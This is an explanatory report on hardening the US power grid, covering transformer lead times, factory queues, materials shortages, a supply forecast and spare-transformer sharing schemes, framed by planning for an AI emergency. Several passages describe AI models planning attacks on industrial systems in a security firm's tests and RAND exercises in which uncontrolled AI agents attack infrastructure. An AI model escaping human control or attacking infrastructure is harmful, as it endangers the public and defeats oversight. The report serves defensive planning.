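# Manufacturing Lead Times and Permitting as Limits on Hardening Physical Infrastructure

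## What is grid hardening, and why does its timing matter for AI risk?

Grid hardening means changing a power grid's equipment, sites or stocks in advance, so that an attack or a disaster does less damage or crews can repair it sooner. Examples include a wall around a substation, a spare transformer in a warehouse and a diesel generator behind a hospital. Most of these measures use ordinary engineering, but many are slow to put in place. A large transformer arrives years after a utility orders it, and some kinds of protection have taken a decade or more to reach the equipment that needs them. A government that waits for an emergency to start hardening will probably get the equipment after the emergency is over.

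### From power plant to home

A power plant generates electricity at about 25,000 volts, and long-distance transmission lines carry it at up to 765,000, according to the University of Idaho's *Energy Sustainability*. Raising the voltage reduces the energy lost as heat. Power is voltage multiplied by current, so a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current, and the heat lost in a wire grows with the square of the current. Going from 25,000 to 765,000 volts cuts the current about 31-fold and the loss in a given wire more than 900-fold. The wires can also be thinner and cheaper. But higher voltages need more insulation, and its cost limits how high engineers can raise the voltage.

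A transformer changes the voltage using coils of copper wire wound around a shared steel core. Alternating current in one coil creates a changing magnetic field in the core, and that field induces a voltage in the other coil. The ratio of turns in the two coils sets the ratio of their voltages, so a second coil with thirty times as many turns as the first delivers thirty times the voltage at about a thirtieth of the current. The transformer that raises the voltage at a power plant is called a generator step-up transformer.

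Transmission lines then carry the electricity dozens or hundreds of miles to a substation, a site where lines meet, with transformers, circuit breakers and control equipment. The transformers bring the voltage back down, in one or more stages, to between 4,000 and 13,000 volts for the local distribution lines. A small final transformer near the customer reduces it to the 120 volts of an American wall socket, as Lehigh University's *Transporting Electricity* describes.

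Two other devices protect all this equipment from faults, such as a lightning strike, a tree across a line or a failure inside a transformer. A circuit breaker is a switch that can interrupt the very large current a fault can produce. A protective relay measures current and voltage and signals the breaker to open when a reading crosses a limit that engineers have set. This usually takes around a tenth of a second and disconnects the faulty section, ideally leaving the rest of the grid running. Older relays were electromechanical, whereas newer ones are small computers, often with a network connection that makes them convenient to manage but also exposes them to hackers.

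The difference between an open breaker and a ruined transformer matters a great deal for hardening. Crews can close a breaker again, often within hours, but a transformer with burnt windings needs a major repair or a replacement.

### How many large transformers the United States has

Americans usually define a large power transformer as one rated at 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA) or more, roughly the average demand of 80,000 American homes. The Department of Energy's *Electric Grid Supply Chain Deep Dive Assessment* (2022) adopted this threshold but noted that the industry has no agreed standard and that some market reports start at 60 MVA. The department estimated that over 90 percent of the electricity Americans consume passes through at least one large power transformer.

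Nobody knows exactly how many large power transformers are in use. The department's range of 4,900 to 6,799 comes from counting units in a 2014 dataset by two different criteria, so the two figures are not low and high estimates of the same quantity. The higher figure counts units rated at 100 MVA or more, with 5,075 in the Eastern Interconnection and 1,724 in the Western, the two largest of the separate grids that serve the country. The lower figure counts units at 230,000 volts or above, with 3,530 in the Eastern and 1,370 in the Western. The dataset covered only those two grids, so both figures leave out the Texas grid.

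The true number may well be higher. The same assessment reports that the United States bought 750 large transformers in 2019, fewer than one in five of them from domestic factories. At that rate, a stock of 6,799 would turn over in about nine years, which is hard to reconcile with the transformers' supposed average age of 40. Some of the purchases were for new power plants and substations, and the trade figures may include smaller units, but an undercount of the stock would also explain the mismatch. According to Reliamag's *The Aging Transformer Fleet*, a trade guide that checked the origin of several much-repeated figures, a 2014 Department of Energy study estimated that the total "could be in the range of tens of thousands".

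The average age of transformers in service is just as uncertain. The Department of Energy puts it at 38 to 40 years, with more than 70 percent of units over 25 and a few still running after 70. Reliamag traced the average back to estimates that industry participants gave at an August 2011 hearing in a trade dispute over Korean transformers, and found no public census that has since replaced them.

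An old transformer isn't necessarily about to fail. An insurer's analysis of breakdowns between 1991 and 2010, also cited in the guide, found that electrical disturbances were the leading recorded cause, ahead of age. Age matters here because replacements for old transformers come from the same factories that would have to replace those lost in an emergency. The department calculated that if each transformer lasts 40 years, at least about 170 reach the end of their lives every year.

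### Preventing damage, holding spares, running without the grid

The most obvious way to harden a grid is to prevent damage. Utilities can build walls and install cameras at substations. They can fit neutral blocking devices, which sit between a transformer and the ground and block the currents that a solar storm drives through long power lines. They can also shield relays and control electronics against the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere. Once installed, these protections need little or no action during an emergency. But they cover only the sites that have them, and each protects against a particular threat, so a substation wall is no help in a solar storm.

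Keeping spares, by contrast, assumes that some equipment will be lost. A utility, a group of utilities or a government buys transformers ahead of time and stores them. A spare is useful whatever destroyed the original, and a modest stock can cover many sites as long as only a few fail at once. But large transformers are mostly custom-built, and a spare has to suit the voltages and layout of the site. Moving it there is also difficult, because the steel core alone can weigh 55,000 to 70,000 pounds. The Government Accountability Office, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in *Electricity Grid* (2023) that utilities and the Department of Energy face several challenges in keeping enough large transformers available, both in use and in reserve.

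Running without the grid means keeping essential services powered through an outage. A hospital, waterworks or telephone exchange can have its own generator and fuel, or batteries, or belong to a microgrid, a small local network that can disconnect from the main grid and supply itself. This protects against any cause of grid failure, including unforeseen ones, but it helps only the places that have it, and usually only while the fuel lasts. The trucks and pumps that bring more fuel may also need electricity.

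These measures can partly substitute for one another. A waterworks with a month of fuel can wait for a spare transformer to come by rail, which it couldn't do with only a day's fuel.

### Lead time and rollout time

Discussions of delay often conflate lead time and rollout time, which call for different remedies. Lead time is the time from placing an order to delivery. In the second quarter of 2025, it averaged 128 weeks for power transformers and 143 weeks for generator step-up units, according to survey figures from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie quoted by Reliamag. Rollout time is the time from the first installation until every site that needs the measure has it.

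Rollout can take much longer than the lead time for equipment. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a protective device has a lead time of 18 months, that 1,000 substations need one, and that crews can install 100 a year because each job requires taking a transformer out of service. Rollout would take ten years, so the last substation would get its device eleven and a half years after the order. Halving the lead time would save nine months, while doubling the number of crews would save five years if the factory could keep up and the grid could spare twice as many transformers at once.

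Replacing a single destroyed transformer, by contrast, involves only one site, so rollout adds little time and nearly all of the wait is lead time plus transport and installation.

Neither measure includes the period before anyone places an order, when regulators write a rule, engineers study sites, and utilities seek funding and permits. That period can last for years, and faster manufacturing doesn't shorten it.

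### Why people concerned with AI risk ask about this

People who plan for an AI emergency use the term to mean a period of days to months in which AI systems, acting on their own or under human direction, threaten harm on a national or global scale. Defenders can update software in that time. ABC News' *Rush is on to patch AI-discovered software vulnerability* (2026) describes how governments and companies worked through the night in October 2026 to install updates, after researchers working with AI found serious flaws in a programming language that about 70 percent of the world's websites depend on. But nobody can install a thousand blocking devices overnight or build a large transformer in a month. AI capabilities are advancing fast, and people disagree about how much warning an emergency would give. An emergency could begin and end within the lead time of one transformer, in which case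 the only new physical defences of that kind available would be those ordered years earlier.

The contrast between quick software and slow hardware is less sharp on the grid than on the web. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that operators of these systems are often short of staff and money, and that they hesitate to test or upgrade equipment because doing so can interrupt a service people depend on. Some of that equipment reacts badly even to unexpected network traffic. A software fix for a substation may therefore take much longer than a night, though still far less time than new heavy equipment.

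An AI emergency could reach the grid in several ways, of which cyberattack has the most evidence behind it. Sabin describes tests in which the security company Frenos gave ten AI models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan an attack. Three of the models produced a successful plan in roughly 90 percent of attempts. Surprisingly, three models that Frenos counted as frontier systems managed only 17.9 to 31.9 percent. Frenos named none of the ten models. The tests covered only planning, and Frenos is in the business of defending against such attacks.

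Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in November 2026 that the country will likely face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, according to ABC News' *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (2026). His agency expects AI mostly to increase the scale and speed of known techniques. Those techniques are already dangerous without AI. Britain and European Union states blame Russia's security service for a December 2025 attack on Poland's grid that could have cut off power to 500,000 people in winter if it had succeeded. Backup power is the physical defence that matters against an attack that only opens breakers, because walls and spare transformers are of little use.

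People could also use AI to help them physically attack the grid. AI might change how many people could attempt this or how well they could coordinate, but the kinds of damage and the remedies would be familiar.

The remaining route is a war set off by an AI emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at the research organisation RAND in which current and former officials and analysts played the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. Players said that an attack by China would be an act of war and call for an assertive response. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted rapid cooperation with China. They could not do both, so a wrong guess might start a war over an attack that no state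 had launched. A war between nuclear powers risks a high-altitude nuclear pulse. The slow part of that pulse drives currents through the grid similar to those from a solar storm, and some of the same equipment protects against both.

An exercise like this gives some idea of what people in those jobs would wish they had in such a crisis, though it is not evidence that one will happen. Many of the players thought that existing systems could be fatally compromised, and they wanted secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure in place before the crisis. In the second half of each exercise, they learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. One week had passed in the game. At the 2025 average lead time, a transformer ordered on the first day would still have been 127 weeks from delivery.

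## Why does a large power transformer take years to arrive?

An American utility that ordered a power transformer in mid-2025 faced an average wait of 128 weeks. A factory can build one in a few months, so most of the wait is spent behind earlier orders. That backlog has more than doubled the wait since 2021. Shortening the queue could therefore save more than a year, compared with the weeks saved by a faster way of winding coils.

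### From specification to shipment

To order a transformer, the buyer's engineers first specify the voltages, the power rating, the cooling, the impedance (which limits the current through the transformer during a fault) and the largest size and weight that can reach the site. They then invite bids, usually from manufacturers they have already inspected and approved, and compare the bids on price and on the energy each design would waste over its life. This typically takes several months, though a utility that has bought the same model before can skip much of it.

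The winning manufacturer then designs the unit. Large transformers can weigh 400 tons, and manufacturers engineer each one for its destination, according to Fortune's *America’s grid upgrade hinges on a 400-ton machine designed in the 1800s* (2026). The buyer must approve the drawings, and each round of corrections adds time, so design usually takes one to several months. Meanwhile the manufacturer orders the parts it doesn't make itself, including bushings (the insulated terminals that carry current through the tank wall) and tap changers (switches that adjust the ratio of turns while the transformer is running). A late bushing can delay an otherwise finished transformer.

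Work on the factory floor starts with the core. Machines cut grain-oriented electrical steel, which carries a magnetic field easily in one direction, into sheets about a quarter of a millimetre thick, and workers stack thousands of them into a frame. Thin sheets waste less energy than a solid block, in which the changing magnetic field would drive large stray currents. Cutting and stacking take one to three weeks.

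Winding the coils often takes four to eight weeks and depends heavily on skill. A machine turns a large cylinder while workers guide paper-insulated copper onto it and make the joints by hand. A loose turn may go unnoticed for years and then give way under the mechanical force of a fault current. Crews then lower the finished coils over the legs of the core and connect them, which adds another week or more.

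The paper in the coils absorbs water from the air, and water weakens insulation, so workers bake the whole assembly under vacuum for several days to two weeks. They then lower it into its steel tank, pump in oil under vacuum to keep out bubbles, and let it stand for a few days while the oil soaks into the paper. The oil insulates the coils and carries away their heat.

Factory tests take a week or two. Engineers measure energy losses and heating, then apply voltages well above the normal level, including pulses that imitate lightning. If a transformer fails, workers may have to dismantle and rewind it, which can add months. If it passes, they drain the oil and take off the bushings and radiators to reduce the weight. Shipping then takes weeks, or sometimes months if the transformer has to cross an ocean.

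On these rough figures, the factory work takes three or four months when nothing goes wrong, and design and purchasing add several more. That fits the usual lead time for large power transformers before the pandemic, which Fayyaz (2026), in *24+ Month Lead Times*, put at 7 to 14 months. The mid-2025 lead time of 128 weeks is about 29 months. If the work has not slowed, at least 15 of those months are extra time spent waiting for a factory slot or for scarce materials and parts.

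### How the queue sets the wait

Suppose a factory finishes 40 large transformers a year and has 100 on order. A utility that orders another today will wait about two and a half years (100 divided by 40). The time it takes to build each transformer doesn't enter the calculation. If each takes four months, about 13 are under construction at any moment and the other 87 are waiting to be built. If the build time fell to two months but the test hall still limited output to 40 a year, about 7 would be under construction and 93 waiting, and the utility would still wait two and a half years. Raising output to 50 a year would cut the wait to two years.

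The same arithmetic shows how quickly a queue can grow. A factory that finishes 40 transformers a year and has 40 on order has a wait of one year, roughly the American average in 2021. If it then receives 55 orders a year, the backlog grows by 15 a year and reaches 100 after four years. The wait is then two and a half years, about what the American average had become by 2025. The factory fails to meet 27 percent of each year's demand. POWER's *Transformers in 2026* reports that Wood Mackenzie estimated a 30 percent shortfall in US power transformers for 2025.

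Manufacturers manage the queue by selling build slots, which are reserved places in the production schedule. If a factory with a hundred orders waiting gives its next slot to an urgent order, that buyer waits months instead of years, and each of the other customers waits about nine days longer. This doesn't work for a hundred urgent orders at once. Even if the factory built them all first, the last would take two and a half years to finish, and the ordinary customers would wait two and a half years longer than they had expected. Ten such factories could share the urgent orders and finish them far sooner, but only if all ten agreed to delay their other customers.

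Large utilities can sometimes use their buying power to move up the queue, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Unnoticed Component That Could Cripple America's Grid*, while small rural cooperatives and town utilities are in a weaker position. After a disaster that destroyed many transformers, though, most buyers would urgently need replacements, and moving one buyer up would push another back.

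### Lead times since 2021

Most published American figures come from one firm's surveys. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* gives an average of around 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 in 2024. Waits for power transformers and generator step-up units have consistently exceeded 100 weeks since 2023, according to EE Power's *Transformer Supply Chain Woes Persist as Energy Demand Grows*. The average for power transformers was 138 weeks in early 2025 and eased to 128 in the second quarter, when step-up units stood at 143, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025). (Trade magazines give 144 for the same survey.)

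More recent averages are hard to find. The law firm Foley & Lardner was still quoting the 2025 survey in the middle of 2026. The Climate Leadership Council's *Grid Supply Chain Security*, published in November 2026, gives an average of 2.5 years, which may be the same figure rounded. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* puts lead times in 2026 above 12 months for most power transformers and above 24 months for the largest. Power Peak Digest, summarising Rystad's research, adds that waits and prices had largely stopped rising over the previous year. The average for large units has probably levelled off at between two and three years, well above its pre-pandemic level.

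Other sources report much longer waits. Dunlop (2026), in *Transformer shortages are straining America’s power grid*, cites analysts at the accounting firm PwC who put lead times at "as long as four years". NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a report by a council that advises the US president on infrastructure, gives a range of two to four years and mentions one American factory with a five-year wait. A Hitachi Energy representative quoted by Utility Dive said transmission-scale units take three to six years, and specialised ones take the longest.

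Such figures describe the slow end of the range, so they are consistent with an average of two and a half years. If nine transformers arrive after 110 weeks and a tenth after 290, the average is 128 weeks. The slow orders tend to be for the highest voltages or for unusual designs that only a few factories can build and test. People also mix up averages and maximums. Wood Mackenzie called 120 weeks an average in 2024, but Utility Dive reported it as the top of a range that began at 80. Global Transmission's *Focus on US grid reliability* gives 210 weeks as the upper limit for that year.

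Some of the longest figures also measure how early utilities order rather than how long they have to wait. Alimento (2026), in *America Makes The Wrong Steel For Its Transformer Supply Chain*, reports that some utilities order five years in advance. A utility might order that early to secure a build slot for a substation it won't need for five years, even if the factory could deliver sooner.

Quoted lead times also depend on when the count starts. Patrick Tarver, a broker who sells transformers from many manufacturers, told POWER that there is no shortage and that he could deliver a standard substation transformer in 12 to 14 months. He counts from the approval of the engineering drawings, which leaves out specification, bidding and most of the design. He also earns a commission by persuading utilities to look beyond their usual suppliers. Still, his figure is close to Rystad's for ordinary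 units. Tarver blames utilities' approval rules and vendor lists, which he says keep faster suppliers from reaching the people who could hire them. If he is even partly right, some factories have open production slots that many American utilities never consider. POWER found the claim hard to check, and noted that utilities have legitimate reasons for testing and cybersecurity requirements.

High-voltage circuit breakers also take years to arrive. Power Peak Digest gives lead times of two to three years for both power transformers and high-voltage breakers in Europe and North America, about twice as long as in 2019. Lead times for switchgear, the general name for breakers and switches with their enclosures and controls, averaged only 44 weeks in the 2025 survey. That category probably consists largely of medium-voltage equipment, which factories make in greater numbers and to more standard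 designs. A utility rebuilding a wrecked high-voltage substation needs both transformers and breakers, so even a utility with a spare transformer might wait two years for breakers.

### Why the queue grew

The shortage is recent. In 2019, American factories used only about 40 percent of their capacity to build large power transformers, according to the Department of Energy's 2022 assessment. Then demand rose steeply. POWER reports Wood Mackenzie's estimate that US demand for power transformers grew by 119 percent between 2019 and 2025. Demand for generator step-up units grew by 274 percent, to almost four times its earlier level. (Fortune's article says that it "nearly tripled", apparently reading the increase as the new total.)

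American factories have probably used up most of their spare capacity. They met about 20 percent of US demand for large units in 2025, according to *Solving the Gridlock*, a report from the energy research organisation RMI. Their share in 2019 was much the same, so if demand has roughly doubled since then, their output must have roughly doubled too. That would take them from 40 percent of their 2019 capacity to between 80 and 90 percent. This is only a rough check, because the sources define the category differently, but it is consistent with the long waits.

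Data centres are one of several reasons for the rise in demand, along with new factories, renewable energy projects and the replacement of old equipment. Each large data centre needs its own transformers, and the power plants and lines that supply it need more. E&E News' *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs* describes manufacturers as overwhelmed by orders from across the electricity sector. Demand grew fastest for step-up units, which developers buy for power plants, including wind and solar farms that would have needed them even without the AI boom. The Wood Mackenzie figures don't show how much of the growth since 2019 came from data centres.

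On the supply side, electrical steel gets the most attention because the United States has only one producer of the grain-oriented kind, Cleveland-Cliffs, which makes it at Butler Works in Pennsylvania. In an interview with S&P Global (2021), the head of the company said that the plant's previous owner, AK Steel, had been ready to close it when Cleveland-Cliffs bought the business. Importing the steel is expensive. The Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers* (2026) describes a 50 percent tariff that also covers foreign-made cores and the cut sheets that go into them. In 2020, 85 percent of US imports of grain-oriented steel came from South Korea. Other US steelmakers could convert capacity to grain-oriented steel, but they can also sell other electrical steels to makers of electric vehicles and motors, and manufacturers have told the Department of Energy that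 some capacity had already shifted to those steels.

Judging by prices, however, steel has not always been the tightest limit. A Wood Mackenzie article, also entitled *Making the connection*, reported that the price of grain-oriented steel had recently fallen by 60 to 70 percent, even though transformers remained expensive. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* found that manufacturers' profit margins on power transformers had quadrupled as demand outran capacity. If steel had been the main shortage, steelmakers should have been able to raise their prices and take much of that profit. It went to the transformer manufacturers instead, which suggests that factory capacity was scarcer than steel. But a lower world price is less help to an American factory that must buy from a single domestic mill or pay the tariff, and Alimento still counts electrical steel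 among the chief bottlenecks in 2026.

Copper, which is used for the windings, also faces a tariff of up to 50 percent. Skilled workers are harder to find, even for manufacturers willing to pay more. Utilities told the GAO in 2023 that supply problems were their most pressing difficulty in keeping enough large transformers, citing shortages of workers and materials and limited factory capacity. A manufacturer can order a second winding machine, but its operators need long training, mostly from experienced winders who are already busy.

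Custom design makes all of these shortages worse. Utility Dive cites a NIAC estimate that the US power system has more than 80,000 types of transformer, large and small. With so many types, a factory can rarely build large units before they are ordered, and a delay in one customer's drawings can leave a production slot empty if no other customer's transformer is ready to fill it.

The United States already imported more than four fifths of its large transformers in 2019, when waits were short, so imports alone can't explain the shortage. But import dependence does affect who decides which orders are filled first. An American utility that orders from South Korea competes with buyers in other countries, and in a widespread emergency a foreign government might tell its factories to serve domestic customers first. Mexico is the largest supplier, with 34 percent of US transformer imports of all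 sizes by value, according to the Climate Leadership Council. It sends about 95 percent of its transformer exports to the United States, so both countries would lose heavily if that trade stopped. The council also warns that factories in friendly countries may rely on Chinese inputs.

### The Johns Hopkins forecast

The most detailed public forecast of the shortage is *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion*, by Yao and Dvorkin (2026) of Johns Hopkins University. It estimates how much equipment the United States will need each year until 2030 and whether there will be enough material to make it. Besides transformers, it covers the converters that connect solar farms, wind turbines and batteries to the grid, backup power systems for data centres, and chargers for electric vehicles.

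They began with the equipment that new power plants will need. For each megawatt of generation, they assumed 1.1 MVA of step-up transformers, 2.25 MVA of transmission transformers and 2.32 MVA of distribution transformers. They then added replacements. In their model, the share of transformers still working after t years is exp(−(t/α)^β), where α sets the typical lifetime and β sets how closely failures cluster around it. With their optimistic values for transformers, α = 49.6 and β = 4.61, half last at least 46 years. The pessimistic values reduce this to 39 years.

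Next they calculated how much material the equipment would require. At their figures of 1,030 tons of steel and 66 tons of copper per 1,000 MVA, a 300 MVA transformer would need about 310 tons of steel and 20 tons of copper. They compared these needs with the amounts likely to reach equipment makers, which they estimated from international production and trade data. When there wasn't enough material, the model first spread the shortage across all types of equipment, then gave transformers priority for whatever was left.

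In the model, supply is sufficient in 2025 and 2026, and copper runs short from 2027. By 2030, steel and nickel are nearly used up as well. The shortages in that year depend heavily on the scenario:

| Scenario for 2030 | Shortage of all equipment | Shortage of transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate growth in demand | 16.0% | none |
| High growth | 28.5% | 14.5% |
| High growth, shorter equipment lifetimes | 28.6% | 12.6% |
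| High growth, trade disruption | 36.2% | 25.0% |
| High growth, existing transformers used harder | 22.3% | 5.0% |

The trade disruption is a 70 percent cut in materials from countries the researchers class as less predictable partners. In the last scenario, operators adjust each transformer's permitted load to its actual condition, which reduces the need for new ones by 10 percent. In the model, shorter lifetimes slightly reduce the transformer shortage because they move many replacements to before 2025.

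The results are sensitive to how much material equipment makers can obtain. Under high growth, Yao and Dvorkin got a shortage of 36.7 percent using the lowest material shares from 2012 to 2021, and 21.4 percent using the highest. Giving equipment makers 6.75 percent more copper reduced the shortage only from 28.5 to 26.0 percent, because steel then became the limit. The starting date of 2027 also depends heavily on projected demand, which nearly doubles that year under moderate growth.

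These figures come from a preprint. News reports on the version published in *Cell Reports Sustainability* in November 2026 give similar numbers but apply some of them to different equipment. Tuddenham (2026), in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*, reports a shortage of almost 15 percent for transformers, or about 25 percent with a trade disruption, which matches the preprint. But the article also gives shortages of 16, 30 and 36 percent for "other" equipment. In the preprint, 16.0, 28.5 and 36.2 percent are the shortages for all equipment, including transformers. Subtracting transformers from the high-growth totals leaves a shortage of about 78 percent for everything else. The journal version may have regrouped the equipment, but more likely the totals were mislabeled somewhere between the paper and the news reports.

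The reports also say that data centres could cause up to two thirds of the shortage. In the preprint, equipment for data centres and vehicle chargers together accounts for only about 15 percent of the high-growth shortage, so most of the two thirds would have to come from transformers and power plants built to serve data centres.

The average lead time for large power transformers rose from about one year in 2021 to more than two years. Trapnell (2026), in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*, repeats a common claim that lead times rose from about six months to more than two years, but those figures probably describe distribution transformers, the small units near homes and businesses. The Congressional Research Service cites an almost identical fourfold rise, to two years, from an early 2024 study of distribution transformers. By mid-2025, the wait for those units had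 fallen to about 30 weeks.

The study has two serious gaps in its treatment of large power transformers. It puts transformers of all sizes into one category, and by its own ratios about two fifths of the capacity is in distribution transformers. It also treats steel as a single material, so it can't show a shortage of the one grade that transformer cores need.

Another limitation is that the model uses material supply as a proxy for factory capacity. Yao and Dvorkin chose this approach because manufacturers seldom publish their capacity, and they acknowledge that real supply may be tighter because the model leaves out lead times and the limits of individual plants. It also leaves out price changes, recycling and substitution, which could ease supply. The model shows no transformer shortage in 2025, when buyers waited more than two years for large units and Wood Mackenzie estimated a 30 percent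 shortfall. Utilities could therefore still be waiting for production slots in 2030, even if the United States secures all the copper and steel in the forecast.

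## How many lost transformers could be replaced from spares, and how fast?

American utilities could probably replace a few lost transformers from spares within a month or two, and several dozen within about three months to a year. Any further replacements would have to be built. These figures are rough because no public list covers every spare, and much depends on whether a spare fits the site and how it gets there. The Department of Energy considers the national stock adequate, but its calculation suits the loss of one substation much better than the loss of many.

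### Who holds the spares

Most spares belong to individual utilities. Some are "cold", meaning disconnected and in storage, while "hot" spares are connected and running but not needed to meet demand. According to the consultancy ICF's *Assessment of Large Power Transformer Risk Mitigation Strategies* (2016), written for the Department of Energy, some utilities also keep retired transformers that still work, or order replacements for ageing ones early and treat them as spares in the meantime. Most of the ten utilities GAO interviewed for its 2023 audit kept spare equipment of some kind. Others said they couldn't afford a spare large transformer, which can cost up to $10 million.

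A few regional grid operators also push utilities to buy spares. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, uses the condition of existing transformers and the odds of a natural disaster to estimate how many spares its region needs. By May 2014, these estimates had led to the purchase of seven spares.

Utilities have also set up several schemes for sharing. The membership figures below come from GAO.

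| Scheme | When members can use it | Does it add transformers? | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare Transformer Equipment Program (STEP) | After a terrorist attack and a presidential declaration of emergency | Some | 57 owners (March 2023) |
| SpareConnect | Any emergency or unusual failure | No | 120 owners (March 2023) |
| RESTORE | After a catastrophe or physical attack that cuts off customers or destabilises the grid | No, it mainly locates and shares them | 18 companies with 40 utilities (October 2022) |
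| Grid Assurance | When a subscriber declares a qualifying event | Yes | 31 companies (March 2023) |

STEP binds its members by contract to sell spares to one another. The Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of investor-owned utilities, started it in 2006. Each member commits spare capacity based on what it would need to recover from losing its five most critical substations in a voltage class. The institute estimated that the original pool would need 71 to 105 transformers, of which utilities already had about 70 percent and members would have to buy the remaining 21 to 31. ICF reported that the pool had grown by 2016, but the current number is confidential.

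Members are required to share spares only if a "coordinated act of deliberate, documented terrorism" disables a transmission substation and the president declares an emergency. After an earthquake or a solar storm, sharing is voluntary and may need extra approval from regulators. The same could be true in an AI emergency, because the attacker may be unknown at first, as in the RAND exercises, and it is unclear whether an attack by AI agents outside anyone's control would count as terrorism.

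Nobody had triggered STEP by the time the Department of Energy reported to Congress in 2024, and there seems to be no public record of its use since. Its members practise the procedure in a drill every summer.

SpareConnect and RESTORE help a utility find equipment that another utility already owns. SpareConnect is an online network of contacts with no central list of spares. In February 2016, a separate database run by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes the grid's reliability standards, listed 178 spare transformers from 34 owners, none of whom had promised to share them. That total equals around 3 percent of the number of large transformers the Department of Energy thinks are in service. GAO did not include the database among the schemes it described in 2023.

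Grid Assurance buys equipment and stores it in secure warehouses for its subscribers. It planned to stock at least 100 transformers, costing $2 million to $10 million each, along with other substation equipment. AEP, a large utility group that part-owns the company, says subscribers can draw on the stock after events including cyberattacks, physical attacks, electromagnetic pulses and solar storms. That makes Grid Assurance far more useful than STEP for the threats in this report, but only for its subscribers.

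These pools can't be added together, because a utility may list the same transformer in more than one scheme. They also leave out many small utilities, even though a small utility may own a substation that a whole region depends on. None of the rural cooperatives or town-owned utilities that GAO interviewed belonged to a sharing scheme. Some worried about the cost and paperwork, and others had never heard of the schemes. These utilities' local mutual-aid agreements mostly cover sending repair crews.

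### Are there enough?

The Department of Energy's finding that there are enough spares relies on a power-flow model, which calculates how much power each line and transformer carries for a given pattern of supply and demand. Analysts used the model to remove all the transformers at one substation at a time and check whether the rest of the grid could cope. By this test, about 17 percent of the highest-voltage substations were crucial. Utilities reported spares equal to 116 percent of the transformers in those crucial substations, and by 2023 their stocks had grown by more than 10 percent.

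This is fairly reassuring about a single bad failure or a single attack, but removing substations one at a time misses those that matter only in combination. Suppose a city gets its power through two substations, either of which could carry the whole load. The model would class neither as crucial, because the city would still have power after losing either one. An attacker or a storm that disabled both would black out the city.

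The 116 percent figure also compares totals, without matching each spare to a site. Suppose there are 100 crucial transformers, 50 each of two designs, and 116 spares, of which 90 fit the first design and 26 fit the second. There are 16 more spares than crucial transformers, but 24 transformers of the second design have no replacement.

People in the industry disagree about how often one transformer can replace another. STEP assumes that transformers in the same voltage class are generally interchangeable, but several people GAO interviewed said that a spare can rarely stand in for more than one particular transformer. The answer depends partly on how much inconvenience a utility will accept. A spare with the wrong voltages is useless, but one with a lower power rating can still carry part of the load. If a spare's impedance differs from that of a transformer running in parallel with it,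 the two will share the load unevenly, and operators may have to run both below their full rating. A utility would reject either kind of spare in normal times but might accept it during a long blackout.

Many spares also stand next to the transformers they are meant to replace. Crews can connect a spare quickly if they don't have to move it, but a fire, flood or attack may destroy it along with the original. If half the reported spares were on the same sites as the crucial transformers, and those sites were destroyed, the 116 percent would fall to 58 percent. A solar storm, however, drives current only through transformers connected to the grid, so a disconnected spare on the same site should survive.

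Utilities also use their spares for routine failures, and long lead times leave them without a spare for longer. Suppose a utility has 50 transformers of one design, of which one in a hundred fails each year, and keeps one spare. It orders a new transformer after each failure. The spare is on hand only if nothing has failed within the last lead time, which has a probability of exp(−0.5L), where L is the lead time in years. With a lead time of one year, the utility has its spare 61 percent of the time. At two and a half years, this falls to 29 percent. Buying a second spare would raise the chance of having at least one to 64 percent, so this utility would need twice as many spares to be as well prepared as before. That is a much larger proportional increase than adding 10 percent to the national stock.

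The department responds that a lost transformer doesn't have to mean a long blackout, because operators can reroute power around a damaged substation and utilities can bring in temporary generators. Rerouting works well when one or two substations fail, because engineers plan the grid for that. It works less well as more fail, since the alternative routes also run through substations. Temporary generators are small. A trailer-mounted diesel generator typically supplies about two megawatts, so replacing a fully loaded 300 MVA transformer would take about 150 of them. A utility could still use a handful to keep a hospital and a waterworks running, which would save lives even if most homes had no power.

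ICF concluded in 2016 that it was very difficult to measure how much the sharing schemes reduce the risk. The department has since answered part of that question, but not how well the stock of spares would meet demand if many substations failed at once, which is the case that matters most for an AI emergency.

### Moving a spare into place

Replacing a large transformer with a spare from elsewhere takes three to four weeks at best, according to the Department of Energy. The utility first has to find a spare with suitable voltages, rating and dimensions, and agree on a sale. Federal regulators approved STEP transfers in advance in 2006, and state regulators have done the same where necessary, so those transfers need no further permission in a declared emergency. Other sales between utilities may need approval even in an emergency.

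Crews at the storage site then prepare the spare for shipping, as a factory would. At the damaged substation, other crews remove the wrecked transformer and check that the foundation can take the spare. Once the spare arrives, they slide or jack it into position, reassemble it, refill it with oil and test it before connecting it to the grid. Much of this requires specialised equipment and trained people, and a contractor can work at only one substation at a time.

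Transporting a transformer causes the most trouble. A typical transformer for the highest voltages weighs about 400,000 pounds, and the largest weigh around twice that. The heaviest usually travel by rail, hung between the two halves of a special railcar called a Schnabel car. Railway engineers must first check every bridge, tunnel and curve on the route, which can take up to nine months if nobody has cleared the route before.

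These cars are also scarce. The Department of Energy counted about three suitable ones in North America. GAO, citing the Association of American Railroads, gave a figure of ten Schnabel cars dedicated to the US electrical industry in April 2023. The counts may differ because only some Schnabel cars can carry the very largest transformers. Some cars will also be unavailable at any given time. One large utility that GAO visited had two special rail cars, and both were out of service for repairs.

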